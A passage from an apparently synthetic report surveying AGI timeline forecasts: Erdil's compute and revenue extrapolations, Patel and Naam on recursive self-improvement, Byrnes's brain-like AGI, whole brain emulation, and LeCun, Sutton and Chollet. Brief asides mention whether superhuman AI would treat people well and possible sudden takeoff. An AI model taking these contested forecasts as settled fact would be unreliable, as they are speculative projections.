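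A company that ran ten thousand times as many automated researchers would get an explosion under the first function, but under the second it would double its speed once and then have to wait for chips. The two functions give similar results at modest speedups, so the roughly twofold acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic doesn't settle which is nearer the truth. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks some of that acceleration probably came from growth in Anthropic's computing power for experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth only in *training* compute. If Tadepalli is right, part of the measured speedup came from relieving Erdil's bottleneck and is therefore evidence for it.

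The futurist Ramez Naam reached a similar conclusion from a different calculation in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), where he estimated that the self-improvement loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. An explosion requires each improvement in AI to lead to another at least as large. Suppose instead that a 10% improvement speeds up research enough to yield a further 2%, which yields a further 0.4%, and so on. The loop is then five times too weak, and the total improvement levels off at 12.5%.

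Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises the evidence behind Naam's estimate. In OpenAI's data, AI automated only short pieces of the research process. Each gain in AI ability produced a smaller speedup than the last, and keeping up the pace took exponentially more chips and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

Naam published that last observation on 27 September, and it was out of date by early November, when METR's report on Anthropic came out. The rest of Naam's argument is compatible with an acceleration, because a weak loop still speeds up progress somewhat before it levels off. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Smith also cites, accept that progress has sped up but find that each unit of it takes more resources than the one before. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder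 to find. Naam conceded that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that the field needs better data. This is fair, since an estimate of the loop's strength made from 2026 data may not describe a company whose researchers are all machines.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who pressed Erdil on these points in 2025, now argues the opposite case. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He starts from mathematics, where AI went from unreliable sums to a Millennium Prize problem in about three years. AI improved fastest in fields where it could practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers, and Patel thinks AI research is such a field.

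Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, gives examples of what an automated researcher could try to improve: how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, had objected that defining a good measure is most of the work, because AI learns to score well on a bad one without gaining the ability it is meant to measure. Patel replies that real breakthroughs improve scores on many measures at once. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating text and images.

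This is a good answer to Erdil's first reason. AI that is disproportionately good at machine learning research wouldn't have to handle every messy job, as long as its discoveries made the next models better at everything. Patel imagines it making as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

Patel cites a study he did with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, that compared public text collections and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the improvement in pre-training (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) than better designs did. Most of the data gains came from filtering text more carefully and generating it artificially. Machine learning researchers can do both without expertise in any other field, so automated researchers presumably could too. But those gains concern text that already exists or that a model can write,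 while Erdil's bottleneck concerns experience for which nobody has a large written record, such as how a good manager handles a difficult month.

These arguments are weaker against the objection that computing power is scarce. A researcher can use checkable measures to see whether an experiment worked, but still needs chips to run it. Patel's argument holds only if AI learns much more from each experiment than people do.

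### Extrapolating revenue to the size of the economy

No benchmark measures the automation of all remote work, so Erdil extrapolates AI revenue instead. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, so these jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, which suggests roughly $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because poorer countries have fewer such jobs, and expects full automation of remote work around the time AI revenue reaches that figure.

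Customers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's AI chips in 2024. Reaching $20 trillion would take a 200-fold increase, or about 7.6 doublings (log₂ 200). At one doubling a year, that would take about 7 to 8 years, which matches the figure Erdil reports.

Erdil expects growth to slow, because it did in the most similar case. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, and has had at most two more doublings since then after inflation. Erdil's preferred curve has the growth rate fall by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes one year and growth slows by the same percentage at each one, the wait depends heavily on that percentage:

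| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Years from $100 billion to $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7.6 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 20% | 18 |
| 30% | 33 |
| 50% (growth along a straight line) | 199 |

In the table, a 10% slowdown adds less than four years, and a 20-year wait requires a slowdown of about 22%. The exact size of the slowdown therefore matters more than Erdil suggests in writing that any slowdown at all leads to a multi-decade timeline. Erdil also considered extending the linear trend in Nvidia's sales since early 2023, which puts the date centuries away, but rejected it as too pessimistic.

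According to Nvidia's published results, its total sales ran at an annual rate of about $157 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and about $272 billion a year later. Another doubling would have produced $315 billion and the straight line $237 billion, so the outcome fell almost halfway between them, much as Erdil expected. At that year's growth rate of 73%, sales would reach $20 trillion in late 2033, about a year later than in the original extrapolation.

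Some AI products have grown far faster than chip sales. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April 2026 that Claude Code, a coding agent that Anthropic first released in February 2025, had passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue. That is 1/8,000 of Erdil's threshold. Besiroglu said in 2025 that $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI would not be much of a surprise, but that $500 billion would change their forecast considerably.

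The threshold is a bigger problem than the growth rate, because it assumes that AI earns as much as the people it replaces. If AI did all remote work at a tenth of the price, its revenue would be $2 trillion, only 4.3 doublings from $100 billion. Competition between developers could easily push prices down that far.

Erdil answers that AI will be expensive to run at first. Agents already use a great deal of computing power to think before each step, and Erdil expects them to need more as they take on long tasks involving images and other people. In the 2025 essay, Erdil assumes that automating remote work will take at least as much computing power as the brains now doing it. Like Cotra, Erdil puts a brain at 10¹⁵ operations per second, but uses the figure to estimate the computing power needed to run AI rather than to train it. All of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 could do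 about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second, the equivalent of four million people. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, the total in 20 years would be about 10²⁶, or ten times that of all human brains together.

The computing power of all human brains is a higher target than necessary for an event that concerns only remote workers. If they were a tenth of the population, AI would need a tenth of the computing power, and less still because chips can run day and night. The comparison also has the same weakness as the biological anchors, since nobody knows whether an AI needs as many operations as a brain to do the same job. Erdil has better evidence in AI revenue, which was only about $10,000 a year for each top-end chip in early 2025. That is close to the average person's share of world output, and it hadn't risen since ChatGPT despite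 much better models. But revenue measures what customers paid, which may be far less than the work was worth to them.

The revenue extrapolation in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gives a much earlier date because its target, an Automated Coder, is much nearer than revenue that matches the wage bill for all remote work.

Erdil expects economic growth to speed up eventually, perhaps enormously. Once AI does most work, its output can pay for more chips, factories and research, and all the inputs to progress grow together. But that feedback starts only after AI has automated much of the economy, so it can't make that automation happen sooner.

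### Which event slow institutions delay

Revenue depends on people buying and using AI as well as on what it can do. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor explain the gap between what AI can do and how much it is used. They argue that AI will be as transformative as the industrial revolution but will spread the way electricity did. In their account, invention comes first, then useful products, then a long period in which organisations learn to work differently.

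Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *What will be left for us to work on?* at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in July 2026. Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one from recursive self-improvement. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but thinks no milestone a company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

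This argument is a reason to expect AI to be used later, but it hardly changes when AI should become capable. It therefore affects forecasts of full automation of labour, economic growth and Erdil's $20 trillion, but has little effect on forecasts of TED-AI or HLMI, which are defined only by what AI can do.

Institutions are also less of a barrier in AI research, where short timelines depend most on rapid automation. Narayanan himself observes in his talk that software engineers and AI researchers have faced pressure to adapt before lawyers or journalists. An AI company doesn't need a regulator's approval or new customers to automate its research, and its staff already use the tools all day.

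Slow adoption could still hold back the capability indirectly. If AI can learn the untidy parts of a job only by doing it in real workplaces, then hospitals and firms that don't let it in also prevent it from learning those parts. That would connect Narayanan's argument to Erdil's point about real-world data. Anyone who expects automated researchers to find a way for AI to learn from much less experience will think that slow adoption would stop limiting the capability early on.

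### From 2045 to 2040, and the debate with Kokotajlo

In April 2025 Erdil told Patel that a system able to do all remote work would arrive around 2045. Besiroglu's date was about five years earlier. By late November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The expected wait had fallen from 20 years to about 13. Patel's summary doesn't limit "full automation" to remote work. If Erdil now includes physical jobs, the forecast has moved by more than five years.

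Erdil appeared on the podcast with Daniel Kokotajlo, and Patel was surprised by how much they agreed on. They differed mainly on the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Both thought either figure was high enough that the world needs a workable plan. They also agreed that antagonising China makes a treaty on superintelligence harder to reach.

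Erdil attributed the gap to the software-only singularity, which Erdil described as something like ten years of progress in six months, and put its probability over the next three years at perhaps 10–20%. In April 2025 the figure had been 10% over ten years, or about 3% for any three years if spread evenly. Erdil therefore now considers it three to six times as likely in the near term, which looks like a much larger change than the move to 2040.

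The two forecasts are consistent if Erdil still puts most of the probability on a slower route. If an explosion before 2029 would lead to full automation by 2040 at the latest, it accounts for 20 of the 50 percentage points that Erdil gives to full automation by 2040. If 2029 begins without an explosion, the chance of full automation by 2040 falls to 30 in 80, or about 38%, and Erdil's median moves later.

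Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not to come in 2027, with 2028 or 2029 also possible, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. On this view, automated researchers would fairly quickly fix faults such as AI's need for far more data than a person needs. Erdil thinks the same faults might cause the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research to fizzle out. Tadepalli makes a related point about the November forecasts. He notes that METR measured how far AI speeds up AI research, whereas people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI. METR's measurement is therefore little evidence against the view that the need for data from other fields will delay that step.

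Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about whether AI systems that vastly outnumber and outthink people would treat them well, and about how reassuring it is that today's systems mostly seem nice. Erdil thinks it is too early for a pause in development.

Erdil predicted that in 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and control robots that do simple chores such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. In 2025 Erdil had said AI was still very far from mastering an unfamiliar Steam game, and Besiroglu had said that finishing one would be a substantial reason to expect full automation sooner. Erdil now expects AI to do this within about a year but still has a median of 2040, so success should change that date very little.

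Success at games would also not favour Erdil over Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027 and must expect it to be good at games. Failure would count against both forecasts. Distinguishing them would require evidence on whether an AI company hands its research over to AI systems and, if one does, how fast its models improve over the following year on the same number of chips.

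## Steven Byrnes and brain emulation: dates that depend on neuroscience

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, thinks language models will never become AGI, whereas Erdil and Kokotajlo both expect AGI to develop from today's models but disagree about how fast. Byrnes expects someone to discover or reinvent the human brain's learning method and use it to build what he calls "brain-like AGI". Whole brain emulation, an older idea, would copy a particular brain without requiring anyone to understand how it learns.

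In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), Byrnes put the new paradigm "probably 5 to 25 years" away, which means 2030 to 2050. The range covers superintelligence as well as AGI, because he expects little time between them. He gave no probability for the range and added "who knows". That October he said his median guess for AGI was somewhat later than 2032. He added a note to the essay in July 2026 but did not change the range.

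### The cortex as an existence proof

The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings and learns vision, language and reasoning from experience. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the fairly small human genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Humans then invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design.

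Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the six layers of the cortex do. Byrnes argues that if one of these theories were correct and complete, programmers could turn it into software that does whatever the cortex does. So far, programmers have produced only toy models. He concludes that a powerful and fairly simple learning algorithm exists but no one has found it yet.

The brain is proof that some algorithm can do what people do. It is weaker evidence that the algorithm will be easy to find, since a short set of genetic instructions can still be very hard to decipher. It also doesn't rule out the view, held by some of Byrnes's critics, that engineers already have most of the algorithm.

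### What Byrnes thinks language models lack

By Byrnes's standard, an AGI could write a business plan, found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue without any human help. He also expects one design to learn any job by itself. He says people who focus on language models would try to get an AI to run a restaurant by collecting the emails of successful restaurant owners or building a simulated restaurant for training, though no human owner has needed either.

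Byrnes attributes the difference to imitation. A language model quickly gains a lot of knowledge by learning to imitate human writing, but this gives it little ability to go beyond what people already know. He thinks brains get their power from reinforcement learning and from planning with a model of the world. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a grammatical sign language without having been exposed to one, whereas a language model trained without any grammatical text would never start producing grammar.

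His most precise argument concerns continual learning. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026) compares a trained language model, whose internal weights no longer change, with a person who keeps learning. In the discussion below it, Byrnes proposes a thought experiment. Developers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data. They then give the finished model several linear algebra textbooks to read as it works. Byrnes predicts that it couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books, for the following reasons:

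1. The model produces each word, or piece of a word, in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the ones before it.
2. Concepts in linear algebra also build on one another. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices.
3. The number of layers therefore limits how many unfamiliar concepts the model can stack up in one pass.
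4. The next pass starts from the same weights, so the model's own notes are as hard for it to understand as the textbooks.

A student with the same books would need weeks, but her brain would change as she studied, and her notes would start to make sense.

One critic replied that the limit applies only within a single pass. A model could explain a matrix in terms it already knows, then build on that explanation in later passes, and reinforcement learning could reward it for writing notes it finds useful. Byrnes answered that such notes are just another page of the textbook, and that no textbook could explain eigenvectors to the model in one pass. Nobody has tested this experimentally. Another reader pointed to a method from Sakana AI that turns documents directly into changes to a model's weights, but Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning.

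The critic also suggested that automating AI research might not require this ability, because the field already has well-developed concepts and plenty of easy improvements left. This point affects the date more than the dispute over notes does, because language models could fail the linear algebra test and still automate the research that leads to their replacement.

Developers have added a great deal of reinforcement learning since Byrnes first made his case. In mid-2026 he argued, in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (Byrnes, 2026), that it is still the smaller part of what makes the models capable. He used an invented example in which imitation raises the chance of completing a task from practically nothing, say 10⁻¹⁰⁰, to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. One can measure each contribution in bits, the number of times the chance doubles:

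- Imitation: log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 322 bits
- Reinforcement learning: log₂(0.9 / 0.001) ≈ 10 bits

Byrnes accepts that the last ten bits make an enormous practical difference, since almost nobody can use a system that works once in a thousand attempts. The calculation is about where the ability comes from, and it doesn't show how much the ability could improve with more reinforcement learning. He sees nothing in language models similar to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that taught itself chess and Go and surpassed centuries of human knowledge in training runs of up to 72 hours. When language models solve open problems in mathematics, he says, experts can quickly understand the solutions using concepts they already have.

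### A claim that few results could refute

In early 2026, in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, Liron asked Byrnes whether language models had gone further than he expected. Byrnes said he had never had a strong view but, if forced to guess, would have been surprised by their progress. He also withdrew his earlier claim that the models would "plateau", pointing out that chess engines are still getting better at chess but nobody expects them to run a company. He now claims that language models will never match people at some kinds of thinking, however much they improve at others.

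By mid-2026 Byrnes described the missing ability as a kind of "figuring things out", especially over long periods, and admitted that he found it hard to turn this into predictions. He was confident that language models would never wipe out humanity, invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy, but nearly any result in the next few years would be consistent with that claim. His 2025 claim that language models would never manage a project like the billion-dollar company provides a better test.

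Byrnes's *p* for superintelligence is close to zero in the formula for averaging over paradigms, so a longer time horizon or a faster coding agent hardly affects his date. His date depends on when somebody finds the other algorithm. He thinks researchers who experiment with small models and publish their results openly are most likely to find it. Their progress doesn't appear in METR's charts or in AI companies' revenue.

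### Why arrival could be late and still sudden

Byrnes guesses that the new method could train a human-level system from scratch with a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²² FLOP, a fiftieth of Cotra's raw estimate of what a brain computes by age 32. At full efficiency, ten Nvidia H100 chips running at about 10¹⁵ operations per second each could do this in just over three weeks, and many universities and small companies could afford them.

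Byrnes also thinks that once the new paradigm can do something impressive that language models can't, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of work. He allows between zero and two calendar years for this. *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same step.

Imitation also explains this difference. Language models became useful early because they could copy what people already knew. A system that learns from scratch has to reach that level without copying, so it looks unimpressive until its developers have solved nearly all the hard problems. After that, they can add more simulated neurons, run it faster and make copies that share what they learn.

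Recursive self-improvement isn't necessary for this. Byrnes uses a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement in intelligence = effort applied / difficulty of improvement

The AI Futures forecasters expect AI to become harder to improve, but they expect research effort to grow even faster because AI will supply it. Byrnes expects similarly abrupt progress, but his forecast doesn't require an increase in effort because he thinks improvement will be easy once researchers have the right algorithm.

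To show that AGI is possible even by 2030, Byrnes notes that it took only five years to get from the first large language models, in 2018, to GPT-4. The next paradigm could also use chips, software and expertise that didn't exist in 2018. But he also says that language models are not AGI and never will be, so their history shows how quickly a new method can become impressive, but not how long one takes to reach AGI.

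### Objections to the sudden arrival

Byrnes argues that a valuable idea can go undiscovered for a very long time, even if it looks simple afterwards. This is his answer to the objection that somebody would have found such a powerful method by now if it existed. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly after years in which they were already possible, but he offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was still unsolved in 2025 despite a $1 million prize, even though its proof might turn out to be elegant.

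Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote the most detailed reply, in the comments on the essay. He expects developers to have a weaker version of any new method first, combine it with language models, and get it working on huge computers before making it efficient. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone would use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. Language models also have a simple core, which he says a 30-page guide could explain, but they took years to develop.

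Greenblatt also questioned the comparison with AlphaZero. He estimated that each tenfold increase in AlphaZero's computing power added 2 to 4 standard deviations of skill, measured among human Go players. Going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one is a gain of about 5.5 standard deviations, which he estimated would take 30 to 300 times the computing power. For AI in general, he expected a tenfold increase to add only about 1.2 standard deviations around the level of top experts, a subject he discussed the same month in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (Greenblatt, 2025). At that rate, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations would take 10^(5.5/1.2), or about 38,000, times the computing power.

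With Byrnes's 2 × 10²² FLOP as the starting point, that comes to nearly 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, around 15 times the estimate for GPT-5. This would be out of reach for someone working in a basement, but not for the largest AI companies. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that any of these companies could quickly give a new paradigm enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain. Greenblatt's figures therefore change who would build the system more than when it would arrive.

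Another commenter argued that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful. If the brain's algorithm contains, say, twenty innovations, a program with only some of them should already work to some extent, and researchers might need years to find the rest. Byrnes replied that a partial version wouldn't impress anyone while language models could do the same things better. A third commenter compared the search to copying a modern steam engine one part at a time. The engine developed from simpler ones that worked, but the copy may do nothing until the last part is in place.

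These replies make it plausible that the public would get little warning. But Byrnes's estimate of 30 person-years or less depends on the last part being easy to find, which the replies don't show.

### Slow neuroscience, or a missing part for language models

Some readers take Byrnes's doubts about language models as a reason to expect a long wait for AGI. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* observed that neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's main algorithm, if it has one. If language models fail, this commenter saw no compelling reason to expect something much better within five or ten years.

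Another reader answered that experiments at the scale of a human lifetime have only just become affordable. A training run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly what a brain computes in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost around $30,000 by 2030. The reader thought this justified at most about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years, unless language models also contributed. Byrnes adds that some 100,000 papers already describe the brain in great detail, and he expects researchers to use them quickly once they understand the overall design.

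A reader who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, thought Byrnes was focusing on the wrong part of the brain. The reader thought that the cortex builds a predictive model of the world much as a language model does, and that AI lacks the structures beneath it. AGI would then be "some extra stuff stapled to an LLM". Another commenter cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who has written that machine learning has already uncovered much of how the cortex works. Byrnes, by contrast, says AI researchers already know about the other components and are missing the cortex.

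If the missing part is an addition to language models, the companies that build them will probably find it first, and progress on the models is good evidence about the date. If Byrnes is right, that progress is little evidence about the date. Greenblatt put about 65% on language models being the key paradigm if AGI arrives before 2035. He included reinforcement learning on top of a language model, and he counted the full automation of AI research as enough. He gave only about 30% to superintelligence made basically by scaling language models. He said he hadn't thought the estimates through carefully.

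The 65% applies only if AGI comes early, which is more likely if the present approach works, so his overall *p* should be lower. In the invented example from this report's first table, AGI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2036 if the present approach suffices and a 35% chance if it doesn't. A forecaster with those chances who gives 65% after an early arrival must have started with a *p* of about 42%.

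Language models could also find the new algorithm themselves, which could make the date much earlier. In 2025 Byrnes doubted this, because he expected them to remain research tools like Google or a programming library. He also said he wasn't sure it mattered, since he worries about what happens after the algorithm is found. His low estimate of the computing power needed, however, makes an early discovery more plausible. Erdil doubts that automated researchers would cause an explosion, because they would have to wait for chips to run their experiments. If experiments on brain-like learning need only a few chips, thousands of automated researchers could try ideas in parallel, and the search could speed up far more than research on language models would. They would help less if the discovery depends on new measurements of living brains.

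### Copying a brain without understanding it

Whole brain emulation would avoid the search for an algorithm by reproducing one brain in such detail that the copy behaves like the original. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, set out three requirements in a 2008 roadmap:

- **Scanning:** microscopes have to record the brain's cells and connections.
- **Translation:** software has to turn the images into a working model, including how strongly each connection acts and how it changes with experience.
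- **Simulation:** a computer has to run the model, together with a body and surroundings for it to interact with.

The roadmap estimated that simulation would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second if simplified neurons are enough, and about 10²² if the model has to include the electrical activity inside each cell. The fastest supercomputer passed the lower figure in 2022.

In 2014 Sandberg ran a model that combined many possible assumptions about computing, scanning and neuroscience. Assuming emulation happens at all, it gave a 25% chance of a human emulation by 2047, a 50% chance by 2059 and a 75% chance by 2074. The median would be later if it included the possibility that emulation never happens.

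At the end of 2025 the work stood far from a human brain:

| Project | Size | What researchers had |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, 1986 | 302 neurons | Wiring diagram of the whole nervous system |
| Adult fruit fly, 2024 | about 139,000 neurons | Wiring diagram of the whole brain |
| Mouse visual cortex, 2025 | one cubic millimetre, about 1/500 of the brain | Wiring diagram, with recordings of some neurons' activity |
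| Mouse cortex, 2025 | nearly 10 million neurons | Detailed simulation that doesn't copy an individual mouse |
| Human-scale model, 2024 | 86 billion simplified neurons | Simulation with connections estimated from brain scans |

The fruit fly brain was the largest that anyone had mapped completely. The human-scale simulation had as many neurons as a human brain, but it didn't copy any particular person's brain because ordinary brain scans can't show individual connections between neurons.

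Extrapolating from the complete maps gives very different dates depending on which maps are compared. From the roundworm to the adult fruit fly, the number of neurons mapped doubled about every 4.3 years. A human brain is another 19 doublings away, which at that pace would take until about 2107. But researchers mapped the brain of a fruit fly larva, with about 3,000 neurons, in 2023 and the adult brain, with 46 times as many, a year later, and extrapolating from those two maps would give a much earlier date.

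Translation may be harder than scanning. Scientists have had the roundworm's wiring diagram for four decades and still can't reproduce everything the worm does, because the diagram leaves out much of how its cells behave. Work on the fruit fly has gone somewhat better. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used its wiring diagram to build a simplified model, which correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. But the model couldn't learn, as an emulation would need to do to perform a person's work.

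### What would move each date

A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's, and a human brain has over 1,000 times as many as a mouse's. Anyone can check an emulation forecast against public milestones. A complete map of a mouse brain, a steep fall in the cost of scanning, or a simulated fly that remembers what the original fly had learned would each justify an earlier date. If none of these has happened by 2040, a median of 2059 will be hard to defend.

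Byrnes's forecast has no such series. The clearest sign of the new paradigm would be a small program that learns unfamiliar skills from little experience and does something language models can't, but he expects that sign at most two years before superintelligence, and perhaps not at all. If a forecaster spread the probability evenly from 2030 to 2050 and no sign had appeared by 2040, the median would move only from 2040 to about 2046, because the next two years or so would look less likely.

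Better brain maps could bring both dates forward, but by different amounts. Byrnes's route needs only enough detail to show how the cortex learns, and a piece of mouse cortex might be enough for that, whereas emulation needs a whole human brain. A convincing theory of the cortex could therefore lead to AGI while emulation was still decades away by human effort alone, and the resulting AI could take over the scanning and translation.

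## LeCun, Sutton, Chollet and Marcus: forecasts that require a different architecture

Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton, François Chollet and Gary Marcus agree with Steven Byrnes that language models will never become AGI, though each has a different idea of what to build instead. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, Chollet created the ARC-AGI tests, and Marcus is a cognitive scientist.

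Someone can accept one of these three claims and reject the others: that language models cannot reach AGI, that a particular alternative can, and that AGI is a long way off. People often conflate them and take these criticisms to mean that AGI is far away. A language model's failure to control a robot is evidence against language models, but it doesn't support LeCun's design, which might fail too. If LeCun's design works, AGI could come sooner than most people expect.

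All four put *p*, the probability that the present approach suffices, close to zero, at least for language models on their own. Their dates therefore depend almost entirely on how soon they expect another approach to work.

### LeCun: predicting the world in abstract terms

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now builds "world models" at his own company, AMI Labs. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun explained the move at a conference in July and called language models a dead end.

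LeCun's usual argument is about data. A four-year-old has been awake for roughly 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in around 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as the text used to train a large language model. He concludes that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. But bytes are a poor measure of how much a child learns from sight, because each moment of vision is nearly identical to the one before. People blind from birth also learn to reason well, though they still learn from touch and movement.

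A language model can give a probability to every possible next word, because its vocabulary is limited. Nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. A model that tries to draw the frame spends much of its effort on details like the leaves on a tree, which it can't predict and doesn't need. LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) avoids drawing anything:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns what the system sees now into a list of numbers.
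2. A second encoder does the same for what the system sees next.
3. A predictor takes the first list, together with any action the system performs, and predicts the second list.
4. Training adjusts the networks to make the prediction more accurate.

If *x* is the present scene, *y* the next one and *a* the action, training reduces

error = distance between Predictor(Encoder(*x*), *a*) and Encoder′(*y*)

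The encoders can omit the leaves and keep the approaching car. They can also produce the same numbers for every scene, which makes the prediction perfectly accurate but useless. Developers prevent this by, for example, penalising encoders whose output doesn't vary from scene to scene.

To plan, the system encodes a picture of its goal and searches for the actions whose predicted result comes closest to it. It performs the first action, looks again and replans. In 2025 Meta trained V-JEPA 2 this way on over a million hours of video and then about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could pick up and put down unfamiliar objects in laboratories it had never seen, with success rates of 65–80%. That shows the method works for simple handling, which is a very long way from AGI. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts AMI's funding at $1.03 billion and reports that current models are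 still brittle, according to preprints by LeCun's circle in May.

LeCun gives only loose dates. In October 2024 he wrote on social media that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, and perhaps much longer. He noted that this hardly differed from the view of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had just said superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Three thousand days from then is late 2032, and a decade is 2034. These dates are close, although the two men were forecasting different events and disagreed about the method.

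### Sutton: learning from experience

Sutton thinks language models contain too much human knowledge. They learn to reproduce what people have already worked out, while he wants an agent to discover things by acting, observing the results and receiving rewards. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast with Sutton and his former student, summarises his view that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. It also sets out their "big world hypothesis" that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's picture of the world is always rough, so the agent has to keep correcting it.

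Sutton described his proposed design, called OaK (for options and knowledge), in a talk in Shanghai in July 2026. An "option" is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking until one reaches the kitchen. In outline:

1. The agent picks out features of its situation that seem important, such as whether it is holding a toy.
2. It sets itself the problem of bringing each of those features about.
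3. It learns an option that solves each problem, by trial and error.
4. It learns what usually follows from each option.
5. It plans by stringing options together, which lets it think in large steps instead of single movements.

The agent then uses what it has learned to find new features, and the cycle continues. Sutton criticised the industry for treating world models as simulators of low-level physics, according to *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026), a Chinese news report on the talk. He wants a model that can answer questions like whether taking a certain job would make someone happy.

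OaK needs a network that can keep learning for years, which ordinary networks can't do. Sutton's group at the University of Alberta trained a network to tell pairs of image categories apart, one pair after another. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th. The group preserved the ability to learn with continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small share of the least useful units. Sutton also says that "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning wipes out old, is "totally curable" with the ideas behind this method. But the published experiment addressed a different fault, in which networks become unable to learn new things.

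In July Sutton left games programmer John Carmack's company to found Oak Lab with Javed. The lab aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, according to Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. In an interview from the same visit to China, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026), Sutton proposed saving power by keeping data in place rather than moving it between memory and processor. He is also involved in a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing, which is developing robots sturdy enough for months of trial and error.

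Sutton admitted in the talk that nobody can build OaK yet, and said AGI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years. Answering an audience question reported in *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？* (金, 2026), he gave a 10% chance that people would understand intelligence at a deep level by 2030, and a 50% chance by 2040. That could happen before anyone builds AGI, or AGI could arrive without it. In the interview that day, he also gave 2040 as the industry's median forecast for general intelligence, which he said could be ten years too late or twenty too early. Anyone who quotes Sutton as predicting AGI by 2040 has probably merged these statements.

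### Chollet: searching for programs

Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns something new, not by how skilled it is, because a system can become skilled at almost anything with enough practice. ARC Prize, the foundation he started with Mike Knoop, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, and just as efficiently. He has long argued that language models mostly reuse patterns from their training data, so they struggle with problems that are truly new.

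His alternative is program synthesis, which he and Knoop are developing at the company Ndea. Suppose a puzzle shows three coloured grids, each with the grid it turns into, and the solver must work out what a fourth would become. A program synthesiser combines basic operations, such as "rotate" or "fill the enclosed area", into short programs. It runs each program on the three examples and discards any that give a wrong answer. It then applies the simplest remaining program to the fourth grid.

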